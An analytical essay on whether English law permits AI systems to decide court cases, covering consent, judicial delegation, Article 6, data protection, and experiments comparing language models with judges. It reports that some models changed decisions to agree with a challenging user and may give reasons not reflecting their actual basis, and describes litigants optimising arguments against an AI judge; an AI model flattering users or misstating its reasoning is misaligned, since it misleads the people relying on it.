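The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece from May 2026, presents the scheme as a step towards AI in the courts. It argues that small, simple cases clog the courts because each needs a human judge, and that opt-in arbitration can establish whether AI gets the right result. Arbitration could establish this only if the association published how often arbitrators overruled the AI's draft, and why. Otherwise a high rate of agreement might mean either that the AI was accurate or that the arbitrators had stopped checking.

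### Whether the consent would be real

Suppose the County Court offered Reid a machine's decision on Friday or a judge's in 11 months. She might choose the machine even if she didn't trust it, because she has already paid for the repair and needs the money. The slower and more expensive the human hearing, the less anyone can tell from her choice what she thinks of machines.

Consent can be valid even when the alternative is poor. People often settle good claims for less than they are worth because they can't face the wait for a trial, and courts enforce those settlements. If Reid may accept £2,500 from Marsh to avoid a hearing, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to accept a program's decision for the same reason.

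The best answer is that the government would be responsible for both of Reid's options. It decides how many judges to pay for, and if it wanted more people to choose the cheap machine, it could let the queue for judges grow without forcing anyone. Vos's condition of fully informed consent does not deal with this, because Reid could fully understand her options and still be able to afford only one. Parliament would need to add something like a maximum waiting time for a human hearing, and to suspend the machine option in any court that exceeded it.

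Consent given in advance is weaker still. Marsh could put a term in his standard contract saying that an AI will decide any dispute, and Reid would probably sign without reading that far. The Arbitration Act 1996 already makes a term that commits a consumer to arbitration automatically unfair if the claim is for £5,000 or less, so such a term would not bind Reid. A law on machine decisions could likewise count only consent given after the dispute had begun. In the United States, the association expects its AI Arbitrator to expand into consumer and employment cases, where one side usually writes the contract. Legal scholars told Bloomberg that lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

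Vos himself warned in Edinburgh of another danger, that the pressure of case numbers "may not pay adequate regard" to whether a machine is appropriate for the type of case, especially in countries with large backlogs. The English figures give this warning some force, because a minister who had saved money by using machines to decide small claims would soon consider using them for the 104,400 asylum appeals. Vos also expects a great deal of dissatisfaction unless courts introduce machine decisions carefully and by agreement.

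Limiting machines to routine cases would not be much of a safeguard, because courts usually label cases by value and type before anybody has looked closely at the evidence. Reid's claim looks routine on the form because it seeks a small sum for a bad repair, but it depends on whether two people spoke on the telephone one day in January. A program could fairly decide many £4,000 claims on the documents and still be unsuited to deciding this one. Somebody would have to sort the cases, and if a program did that too, perhaps nobody would notice when it sorted one wrongly.

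Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the body behind the human rights convention, would guarantee effective access to a human judge in every case and never let generative AI's output bind anyone. Vos is less strict and would let the parties agree beforehand to be bound. As a compromise, the machine could propose a decision that took effect only if neither side objected within, say, 28 days. Reid and Marsh would then be consenting to a result they had seen, which is better than agreeing to an unknown one. But any loser could object at no cost, so the court would save money only if many chose not to.

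## Whether English law could let a machine decide a case

If a district judge let a program decide Anna Reid's claim against her builder, an appeal court would almost certainly set the judgment aside, even without the position statement. English law gives particular people the power to judge and does not let them delegate it. The statement's ban on AI determining outcomes therefore mostly restates existing law. The statement adds more where a judge makes the decision but relies heavily on AI, because appeal courts have been surprisingly tolerant of judges who borrow other people's work.

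### Appointment and delegation

A district judge must be a qualified lawyer with at least five years' legal experience. The Judicial Appointments Commission selects candidates solely on merit and must be satisfied that they have good character. The King appoints district judges on the Lord Chancellor's recommendation. They swear the judicial oath and must retire at 75.

The statutes refer to a "person", a word that in English legislation can include a company. No Act expressly requires a judge to be human, presumably because nobody thought it necessary, but a program can't qualify as a solicitor, and a retirement age of 75 makes no sense for one. The Supreme Court read the Patents Act in a similar way in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), holding that an AI system called DABUS could not be an inventor because the Act meant a natural person. Birss, who had heard the case in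 the Court of Appeal, dissented on the result but agreed that a machine could not be the inventor.

A judge also may not pass a decision to somebody else. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended some London dockers, although the power to discipline them belonged to the local dock board, which had left the matter to the manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were invalid. Lord Justice Denning said that no judicial tribunal can delegate its functions "unless it is enabled to do so expressly or by necessary implication".

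The Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018 has since allowed procedure rules to give certain judicial functions to authorised court staff, though not the power to send anyone to prison. Software is not a member of staff, so the committees that write the rules could not use this Act to authorise an AI judge.

The law is less strict about how judges reach the decisions they make themselves. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a judge had copied about 94% of a judgment from the winning barrister's written submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised this, and Sir Stephen Sedley remarked that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy". But the court dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the losing side's case. Scottish Legal News reports that the position statement bars AI from displacing judicial reasoning,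 so a judge who copied that much from Copilot would probably breach it, but after *Crinion* the judgment might still survive an appeal.

The general law may require judges to disclose more about their use of AI than their AI policies do. Judges in ship collision cases can sit with nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise on seamanship. The Court of Appeal held in *The Bow Spring* (2004) that the parties must be able to comment on the assessors' advice before the judge relies on it. Judges do not generally have to disclose that they have used AI. But if the judge in Reid's case asked Copilot how a careful roofer would have sealed an old skylight, and relied on the answer, Tom Marsh could argue that he should have had a chance to reply to it.

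### Whether an AI system could be an Article 6 tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998, entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers criminal charges and disputes over civil rights and obligations, including Reid's claim. It does not cover asylum appeals, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Maaouia v France* (2000) that decisions on the entry, stay and removal of foreigners fall outside it. Article 6 would therefore not prevent an AI judge from deciding asylum appeals in the tribunal with the record backlog, although other parts of the Convention and the ordinary English law of fairness would still apply.

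Vos called it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever be such a tribunal. The European court does not appear to have answered it. Article 6 does not mention judges or human beings, whereas Article 5 requires the police to bring an arrested person before "a judge or other officer". The court has also defined a tribunal by its function, in terms that a program could fit. In *Belilos v Switzerland* (1988), it described a body that decides matters within its competence by applying rules of law, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner.

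The requirement that the tribunal be established by law is harder to meet. Iceland's justice minister had replaced four of the 15 candidates whom an expert committee recommended as judges for a new appeal court. In *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), a man whom one of the replacements had helped to convict of driving offences won his case in Strasbourg. The court said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which means both technical competence and moral integrity. Tests could measure a program's competence, but it is not clear what moral integrity would mean for one. The judges were not thinking about machines, though, and a later court could treat the remark as applying only to people.

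A tribunal's independence depends on how its members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. In *Starrs v Ruxton* (1999), a Scottish court ruled that temporary sheriffs, judges on one-year appointments, were not independent, even though nobody had shown that any of them had favoured the prosecution. The reason was that the government's chief prosecutor in effect decided whether they stayed. A ministry that could replace an AI judge with a new version whenever it liked would have at least as much control.

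A machine's decision is much more likely to comply with the right to a fair hearing if it is only the first decision in the case. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Öztürk v Germany* (1984) that officials may punish minor traffic offences, provided the driver can take the case to a proper court. The House of Lords applied similar reasoning in *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003). A homeless woman had refused a flat, and a council officer reviewed the offer and found it suitable. The officer was not independent of the council, but the Lords held that the woman's right of appeal to a judge made the process fair as a whole, even though the judge could not decide all the facts again.

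The ordinary courts are an exception. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the European court held that a trial court must itself meet Article 6, so a sound appeal does not excuse a defective trial. An AI judge in the County Court would therefore have to qualify as a tribunal itself. A separate service probably would not have to if its decisions were provisional and either side could start again before a district judge.

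People can also give up Article 6 rights, as they do when they choose arbitration, but the choice must be free. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), a butcher accused of overcharging for pork paid 10,000 francs to end the case, because the prosecutor would otherwise have closed his shop until the trial. The court held that he had not freely given up his right to a trial. A long wait for a human judge puts the same kind of pressure on Reid, though less of it.

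### Data protection law

Until this year, the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on personal information, broadly prohibited important decisions made solely by computer, with exceptions such as when the person consented or the law authorised the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule, Article 22, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. In his Edinburgh lecture nearly three months later, Vos said that Article 22 of the GDPR "seemingly prevents" automated decisions that affect people's legal rights. He quoted the older wording, which still applies in the EU but no longer in the UK.

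Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly serious way. A program's judgment against Marsh would be both. The body responsible would have to do the following:

- give him information about the decision
- let him make representations about it
- let him obtain human intervention
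- let him contest it

In practice, the person who intervened would have to be a judge, because a civil servant who altered a court's judgment would undermine judicial independence. These rights apply only to individuals, so if Marsh traded as a limited company, the company would have none of them.

The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires or permits the decision and there is a substantial public interest in it. Most asylum appeals and every injury claim would come under these rules. Reid's claim might too, if the program took into account Marsh's explanation that he had not returned to the roof because he was recovering from an operation.

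Courts are exempt from parts of the UK GDPR, but apparently not from Article 22. Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Exemptions etc from the GDPR* (2018), disapplies certain "listed" provisions when a court or judge acts in a judicial capacity. The heading of that part of the schedule refers to Articles 13 to 21 and 34, which include the right to see one's own data. LexisPSL's *UK GDPR and the judicial exemption* (2023) reports that the High Court read the exemption broadly in *X v Transcription Agency* in 2023, finding that judges act in a judicial capacity in more situations than internal guidance had suggested. That ruling affects when the exemption applies but does not add to the articles it covers.

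Enforcement would be awkward, because the 2018 Act prevents the data protection regulator from supervising courts' judicial work. Marsh would have to ask one court to enforce the safeguards against another. Ministers could also change what counts as meaningful human involvement through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament.

Data protection law controls how organisations use personal information. It does not give a machine authority to judge, so a court that provided every safeguard would still need a legal power to let a program decide a case.

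The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges to interpret facts and apply the law, and it requires effective human oversight of them. Its introductory recitals add that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, which is almost exactly the English judges' position. The Act does not bind English courts, because the UK has left the EU, but it may still influence the products they can buy, since companies that sell to courts across Europe will want to build one version.

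EU courts might still refuse to enforce an English judgment made by a machine. Under a Hague convention that took effect for the UK in July 2025, they generally enforce English civil judgments, but may refuse if the proceedings were incompatible with fundamental principles of fairness. A creditor with a machine's judgment against a French company might therefore be unable to enforce it in France.

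### Default judgment

English courts already issue many judgments that no judge has considered. If Marsh does not respond within 14 days of receiving the details of the claim, Reid can file a form asking for judgment, and court staff will enter it for the £4,000 with interest and costs. Most County Court judgments for money are default judgments like this one.

Default judgment is a poor precedent for an AI judge because the court gives it without deciding whether Marsh sealed the roof badly. The rules attach a consequence to his failure to respond, and a clerk or a simple program can check whether the deadline has passed. To decide a defended claim, an AI would have to determine which of two people was telling the truth. The court can skip that question in a default judgment because the defendant has not raised it.

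The rules also require a judge to cancel a default judgment that the court entered too early, and allow a judge to cancel one if the defendant has a real prospect of defending the claim. This matters because some defendants never receive the papers, often because they have moved house, and learn about the judgment only when a lender turns them down.

Small changes to the case can make a judge necessary. If Reid had asked for damages without naming a sum, a judge would have had to decide the amount. If Marsh had returned the wrong form with "ask her about the skylight" written across it, somebody would have had to decide whether that was a defence. Software that treated the form as no reply would be making a judicial decision, even though the step would look clerical.

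### Automatic online conviction

Parliament went further in criminal law. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created a procedure by which an adult can become guilty of a minor offence without any magistrate considering the case. It works as follows:

1. The prosecutor serves a written charge, and the accused receives the offer of an automatic online conviction.
2. The accused pleads guilty online and agrees both to the conviction and to the penalty.
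3. The conviction follows automatically, with a fine fixed in advance by regulations.
4. The offender receives a notice of the penalties and has 28 days to pay.

Only offences that carry no prison sentence and can be tried only by magistrates are eligible. A magistrates' court can cancel a conviction or penalty that it considers unjust. A single magistrate who is inclined not to cancel a conviction must pass the decision to a larger bench, where both sides can speak.

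The procedure is in force, but it seems nobody can use it. The relevant sections of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 took effect on 7 November 2023, and they apply only to offences named in regulations that both Houses have approved. In December 2023 the government proposed draft regulations covering three offences: travelling by train without a valid ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing without a rod licence. According to the UK Parliament record, proceedings on the draft ended in both Houses on 23 January 2024. More than a year later, the official legislation website still described the regulations as a draft that ministers had not made. The most likely explanation is that the government withdrew them.

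A fare dodger would have paid a fine of £66, a surcharge of about £26, up to £10 in compensation and the prosecution's costs. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft described an "entirely automated process" with a short cooling-off period, and promised a review within two years with a view to adding offences. The scheme had plenty of room to expand, since the ministry's *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, an assessment of the original proposal, put the number of minor cases with no identifiable victim and no possible prison sentence at around 890,000 a year.

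The government insisted that defendants would not be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", according to The Legal Education Foundation. That is a fair description of the fine, which would have been the same for everyone who committed the same offence in the same circumstances. It is less reassuring about costs and compensation, because the Act lets the prosecutor, who is the defendant's opponent, set both amounts.

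As with default judgment, the system would not have weighed any evidence. A passenger who admits having no ticket supplies the only fact that matters. If she says the ticket machine was broken, she has to plead not guilty, and magistrates then decide whether to believe her. The scheme's main weakness is that people may plead guilty to finish the matter quickly, without realising they had a defence, and a program that accepts every guilty plea would convict them anyway.

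Human magistrates have also sometimes missed errors. Under the existing single justice procedure, one magistrate decides minor cases in private on written evidence, with a legal adviser. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate declared about 74,000 fare evasion convictions void because train companies had used the procedure for offences it did not cover. A simple automated check of the offence against the permitted list would have prevented these convictions.

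### What Parliament could authorise

Parliament can make or repeal any law, so it could give an AI system the power to decide civil claims. It could reuse wording from section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the minister's benefit decisions. Claimants can appeal to a tribunal, so Parliament did not have to treat the computer as a judge.

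A bill for small claims would probably need at least these provisions:

- a power for the system to decide defined kinds of dispute, and a named body responsible for it
- a rule treating its decisions as judgments of the County Court, so that bailiffs can enforce them
- authority to use health information and other sensitive data
- a right to a fresh hearing before a judge

The 2022 Act offers a model for the second item, because it requires everyone to treat an automatic conviction as if a magistrates' court had made it. Parliament can therefore declare that a decision has a court's authority even when no court has acted.

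Construction law offers a model for the fourth. Either party to most building contracts made since 1 May 1998 can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide it. The loser must comply straight away but can later take the whole dispute to court or arbitration. Contracts with homeowners like Reid are generally outside the scheme. If the scheme covered her and a program replaced the adjudicator, Reid could have her money within weeks, and Marsh could still take the question of the phone call to a judge. This would fit Article 6 much better than a machine whose decision was final.

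Parliament could leave out the fresh hearing. The minister in charge of a bill must tell Parliament either that the bill is compatible with the Convention or that the government wants to proceed anyway. A senior court could later formally declare the Act incompatible with Article 6, but the Act would stay in force until Parliament changed it. The Convention would still bind the UK in international law, and Marsh could take his case to Strasbourg.

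Ministers could not reach the same result with a vague general power. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because an Act that let the minister set fees did not let him set them so high that people could not afford to bring claims. Judges would likewise look for clear authority before accepting that Parliament had meant to replace them. They would also be reluctant to read an Act as protecting the machine's legal errors from challenge, since the Supreme Court refused in *Privacy International* (2019) to read a clause as giving a surveillance tribunal that protection.

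But if the Act's words were clear, the position statement would not help anybody who objected to the scheme. If Marsh asked a district judge to ignore the program's decision, the judge would still have to apply the Act, because judges swear to do right "after the laws and usages of this realm". The steering group could refuse to approve the software, but Parliament could then give the power of approval to another body. Parliament could also send small building disputes to a new agency with its own computer instead of to the courts, and the judges' policy would not cover that agency.

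## How AI compares with human judges in experiments

Whether Parliament should ever pass such an Act depends partly on how well AI decides cases. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best models apply clear law to agreed facts at least as reliably as judges. The results for close cases are much less reassuring, and there is very little evidence about disputes like Anna Reid's, where the judge must first find out what happened.

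### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had carried out on 31 US federal judges and a group of students. This time the decision-maker was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each participant decided a simulated appeal from a lower court in an international war crimes case.
2. Some versions of the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and others did not.
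3. In some versions the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, and in others it was not.
4. The researchers compared the results across the four combinations to see which change had affected them.

A decision-maker who simply followed the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal. GPT-4o and the students did this. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

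"Correct" here means consistent with precedent. GPT-4o did better than the judges on that measure, but so did the students, and Posner and Saran point out that most people would not think the students qualified to judge. They think that whether the model was a better or worse judge depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

The human sample was also small. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the file, so only about eight saw each version, and one vote could change a group's result by more than 12 percentage points. In addition, few federal judges regularly deal with international criminal law.

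### A road accident

Posner and Saran's next experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, a driver injured a friend in an accident while giving them a lift, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. GPT-5 and the judges had to decide which American state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard. A fixed rule might select the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might select the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute.

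GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. In a lecture on 16 April 2026, Posner said the judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

The perfect score is more impressive for the rule than for the standard. "Correct" meant the answer a straightforward reading of the law would give. But a flexible standard allows a judge some discretion, so a judge who reached a different answer may not have made a mistake. In Reid's case, a court can decide whether she sued within the six-year time limit by counting, but it has to use judgment to decide whether Tom Marsh used reasonable care on her roof.

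Other research also suggests models are good at explaining settled law. In Nyarko and Salinas's 2026 study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 US law professors compared answers to 40 questions about contract law without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, against 12% of those written by professors. The questions were the kind students ask a tutor, so the professors were not assessing court judgments.

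### Law and fairness

Judges often have to balance a rule against the fairness of applying it to a particular person. One of the 12 UK judges quoted in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* said that law is not pure logic but "a matter of practical reasoning", and that a judge has to notice when logic is leading to the wrong result.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the balance between following the law and doing justice in six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions on short written cases. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy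 for the parties or to predict what a judge would do.

This would be a practical problem in the County Court, where the rules require judges to deal with cases both justly and at proportionate cost. If Marsh sends in his photographs late, the judge has to weigh the missed deadline against the value of the evidence. A program that could follow only one instruction at a time would be bad at this. But *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* also cites evidence that in hard cases chatbots sometimes follow the letter of the law and sometimes its spirit, much as people do, so the result may depend on the cases and the instructions.

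### Consistency and bias

AI's clearest advantage is consistency. Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentencing by GPT, Gemini and Claude with that of 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

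The researchers treat closeness to that average as a measure of accuracy, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence. This is a weak measure. Suppose three judges impose 4, 6 and 11 years, an average of 7. If a program always imposes 8 years, its sentence is one year from the average, while the judges' sentences are 2.7 years from it on average. But if the proper sentence is 10 years, the judge who chose 11 is closer than the program. A program does well in this comparison by imposing typical sentences, which is useful if the main problem is that sentences depend too much on which judge hears the case.

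Low variation also doesn't show whether a program is biased between groups, since one that added a year to every foreign defendant's sentence would be perfectly consistent. To find that kind of bias, researchers would have to change only the defendant's name or nationality. The sympathy tests are some help because they show that GPT-4o and GPT-5 could ignore an openly favourable or unfavourable description, but they are a poor guide to subtler influences, such as the way a litigant writes. English courts would need separate tests, on English cases, before they relied on any model's neutrality.

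### Close cases and better advocates

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on harder cases, US appeals on which the judges had disagreed. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were correct only slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. The models agreed with one another more than with the courts, possibly because they had learned from similar legal texts.

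The researchers expected a good model to score only a little over 50%, because expert judges had split on the same questions. For comparison, when three judges split two to one, two-thirds of them agree with the result. All three AI models are now old.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models to see whether the better advocate wins regardless of the case. The study used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of the same or other models acted as the judge. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won half the time if the quality of advocacy had not affected the judge.

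The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the model acting as judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the best commercial models favoured the stronger one in about 66% to 79% of trials. Some of this influence is desirable, since courts hear argument so that good points can change the result. Advocates also did slightly better when given the points that real lawyers had made, so the legal content had some effect. However, no human judges took part, and they are also open to persuasion, which is one reason clients pay so much for leading barristers.

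The effect of order is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, many results changed. In a separate test, they had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the side it had ruled against, with or without a reminder of its first decision.

| Model acting as judge | Result changed when the order was swapped | Changed its decision, first decision not shown | Changed its decision, first decision shown |
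|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Where a model had two reasoning settings, these figures are for the higher one, except for GPT-5 nano. Some of the changes would have happened anyway. Without arguments, Gemini departed from its most common answer in 8% of runs, so ordinary variation might account for much of its 11%. Claude did so in only 3%, so its 18% is more clearly an effect of order.

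Claude's last figure matters for judges who use a chatbot as an assistant. Claude was far more likely to change its decision when the argument came as a reply to that decision, which suggests a tendency to agree with the user. If a judge challenged such a model's view of Reid's case and the model then agreed with the judge, the judge would learn very little about who should win.

Models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from human judgments. This matters in practice because a US appeal judge has already consulted an AI model on whether fitting an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not determine the result of the case.

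### Conflicting evidence

Trial judges spend much of their time on facts, and *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most useful experiments on this part of their work. The researchers simplified six real criminal cases from Poland and divided the evidence in each into a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 then rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty, from 1 to 10. Each model gave 720 ratings under the standard instructions. The researchers compared these with 715 ratings from an earlier experiment with about 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

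Nobody knew the right answer, so the experiment tested whether ratings of guilt stayed the same when the order of the evidence changed. People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in people, and much smaller than in GPT-4o, but GPT-5.2 was still less consistent than a court should be.

Half the trials also required a provisional rating after the first part of the evidence. This requirement increased GPT-4o's final rating of guilt whichever order the evidence came in, but increased GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came last. A court that asked a model for a first impression and then added the defence papers might therefore get a different answer from one that supplied the whole file at once.

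The researchers tried to remove these effects with better instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by about a third of a point, but did not remove it. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased the effect by about 0.4 points. English judges have long believed that having to give reasons improves a decision, but this result suggests that the same requirement may not help a machine. The test was not quite fair to the models, though, because they had to reply with only a number, without first writing out their reasoning, which a court would presumably allow.

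### How little of this uses English law

The only English cases in these tests are five of Suttle and Lillis's 15 appeals. The quality of the advocate affected the best commercial models less in those five than in the American cases. When the advocates had only the facts and the legal question, the stronger one won about 59–61% of the English trials and 67–73% of the American ones. Suttle and Lillis suggest that models may identify good legal points more easily in American law because they have more knowledge of it. But with only five cases from each country, the difference may be due to the choice of cases.

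The best-known test of English legal knowledge covers legal advice rather than judging. It has 50 hard questions from ten areas of practice, set at the level of a solicitor two years after qualifying, according to Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark*. The best model scored 4.4 out of 10 in October 2023. By February 2025 OpenAI's o1 had reached 6.4, according to Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores are now better evidence of rapid progress than of what AI can do.

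Researchers have also tried to predict the decisions of employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) describes AI prediction of UK decisions as relatively under-explored. It separates decisions on the merits from those that end a case on technical grounds, such as a missed procedural step. This matters because a program could predict many dismissals correctly without assessing whether the employer had treated the worker fairly.

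Another weakness of prediction is that the facts usually come from the published judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding who should win. A judge who did not believe Reid might dwell on her mistake about the date of the phone call when summarising her evidence, and a program could learn to predict the result from the tone. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, and *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) investigates it in employment tribunal cases. A fair test would give the program only what the judge had before the hearing.

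A newer test of human rights cases is more relevant to English courts, which must take account of the Strasbourg court's decisions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on 30 Strasbourg cases published since April 2025. Law students assess the quality of the model's reasoning as well as whether it predicted the result. Using recent cases reduces the risk that the model has already seen the answer.

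*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (November 2025) describes how several models, including GPT-4.1, took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. The models were already several months old. On average, 72% of their facts were correct, but less than 40% of their legal reasoning was. The human examiners warned of "deceptive fluency", because some answers looked like real judgments until one read them carefully. These results suggest that perfect scores on one American road accident case do not carry over to a long written decision in a smaller country's law.

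### What the tests leave out

In every experiment here, the decision-maker gets a finished file, whereas a judge hearing a case can ask for more evidence. In Reid's case, the district judge might ask Marsh whether he had his phone with him on the day of the call, or tell Reid to bring the full phone bill. A system that decided only on the papers would have to guess, or rule against whoever had the burden of proof. None of the experiments measures whether a model can identify when it needs another document.

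The experiments also leave out live witnesses. This gap may matter less than it seems, because judges know that a confident witness can be wrong. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt said that in a commercial case it was best to rely little on witnesses' recollections and to draw conclusions from documents and known facts. A language model could do much of that. But Reid and Marsh left few documents, so the judge will learn most from questioning them, and researchers have not yet properly tested models on that task.

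New legal questions are difficult to test for a different reason. GPT-5 could score 100% because existing law already settled the answer. If a court has never decided whether a homeowner must give a roofer's insurer a chance to inspect the damage, there is no answer to mark the model against. Researchers can assess how well the model argues, but experts disagree about that too. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare arguments, the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

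The biggest omission from the experiments may be parties who adapt their arguments to the AI judge. The AI advocates in the persuasion experiment wrote honest arguments without knowing which model would decide. A company that often appeared before the same AI judge could buy access to the model, test a thousand versions of its argument and file the one that won most often. Some models in the experiment already favoured the side that made more points, and others the side that made fewer. A company could easily exploit either preference. A lawyer may know a human judge's habits, but can't test arguments on that judge beforehand.

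Schwartz, the Californian judge, wants courts to use only tools validated for the particular task, and to keep measuring accuracy, consistency, appeals, litigants' confidence and differences between groups while using them. The experiments so far cover only accuracy and consistency at all well.

### What the results mean for the ban

The results weaken one argument for the position statement's ban, that AI can't analyse law well enough. The AI Guidance's criticism of chatbots' legal analysis was out of date as a general description by October 2025, given how well GPT-5 could answer a clear legal question. Sir Geoffrey Vos's prediction that machines will become as reliable as judges in many routine cases looks plausible where the parties agree on the facts.

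Error remains a good reason for keeping AI away from disputed evidence and close cases, at least for now. A litigant should not win because the court's software read his statement second. But this reason could weaken as the technology improves, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 shows how quickly that can happen. Courts could also reduce the problem by running each case in both orders and sending it to a judge whenever the answers differed. If the answers matched, the order had not mattered, though the answer could still be wrong.

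The argument from accountability does not depend on how well AI performs in these experiments. Even a model that decided every small claim correctly would hold no judicial office and could not answer for its decisions. Birss does not base his case for human judges on machine error, so he could accept all of these results without changing the rule.

Posner said in his lecture that AI systems give plausible reasons, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". This problem is partly relevant to both arguments. Suttle and Lillis saw a crude version of it when a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favoured the other. Better technology might solve the problem, which would make an AI's reasons more useful to a losing party who wanted to appeal.

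Accuracy is also no basis for choosing who should decide a case when the law allows either answer. Posner told the audience that in such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

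## Whether a judge's checking keeps the decision human

A judge who signs whatever an AI produces has not really decided anything. To prevent this, the position statement requires a judge to review, verify and approve every AI output. That protects litigants only if judges notice when an output is wrong or one-sided. Experiments, mostly outside the courts, show that people often don't notice. There is less evidence on judges, and it is more mixed.

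### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention something visible on the instruments, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students with no aid. When the aid recommended an action that fully reliable instruments contradicted, they followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

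A student who expects an alert stops watching the dials, and a judge who has had ten good AI summaries in a row similarly has less reason to read the file carefully.

Anchoring is the pull of a number on later estimates, even if the number is irrelevant. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Some judges only set damages for a badly injured man, and they awarded $1,249,000 on average. Before setting damages, others ruled on a hopeless argument that his claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The judges who heard that argument awarded $882,000 on average.

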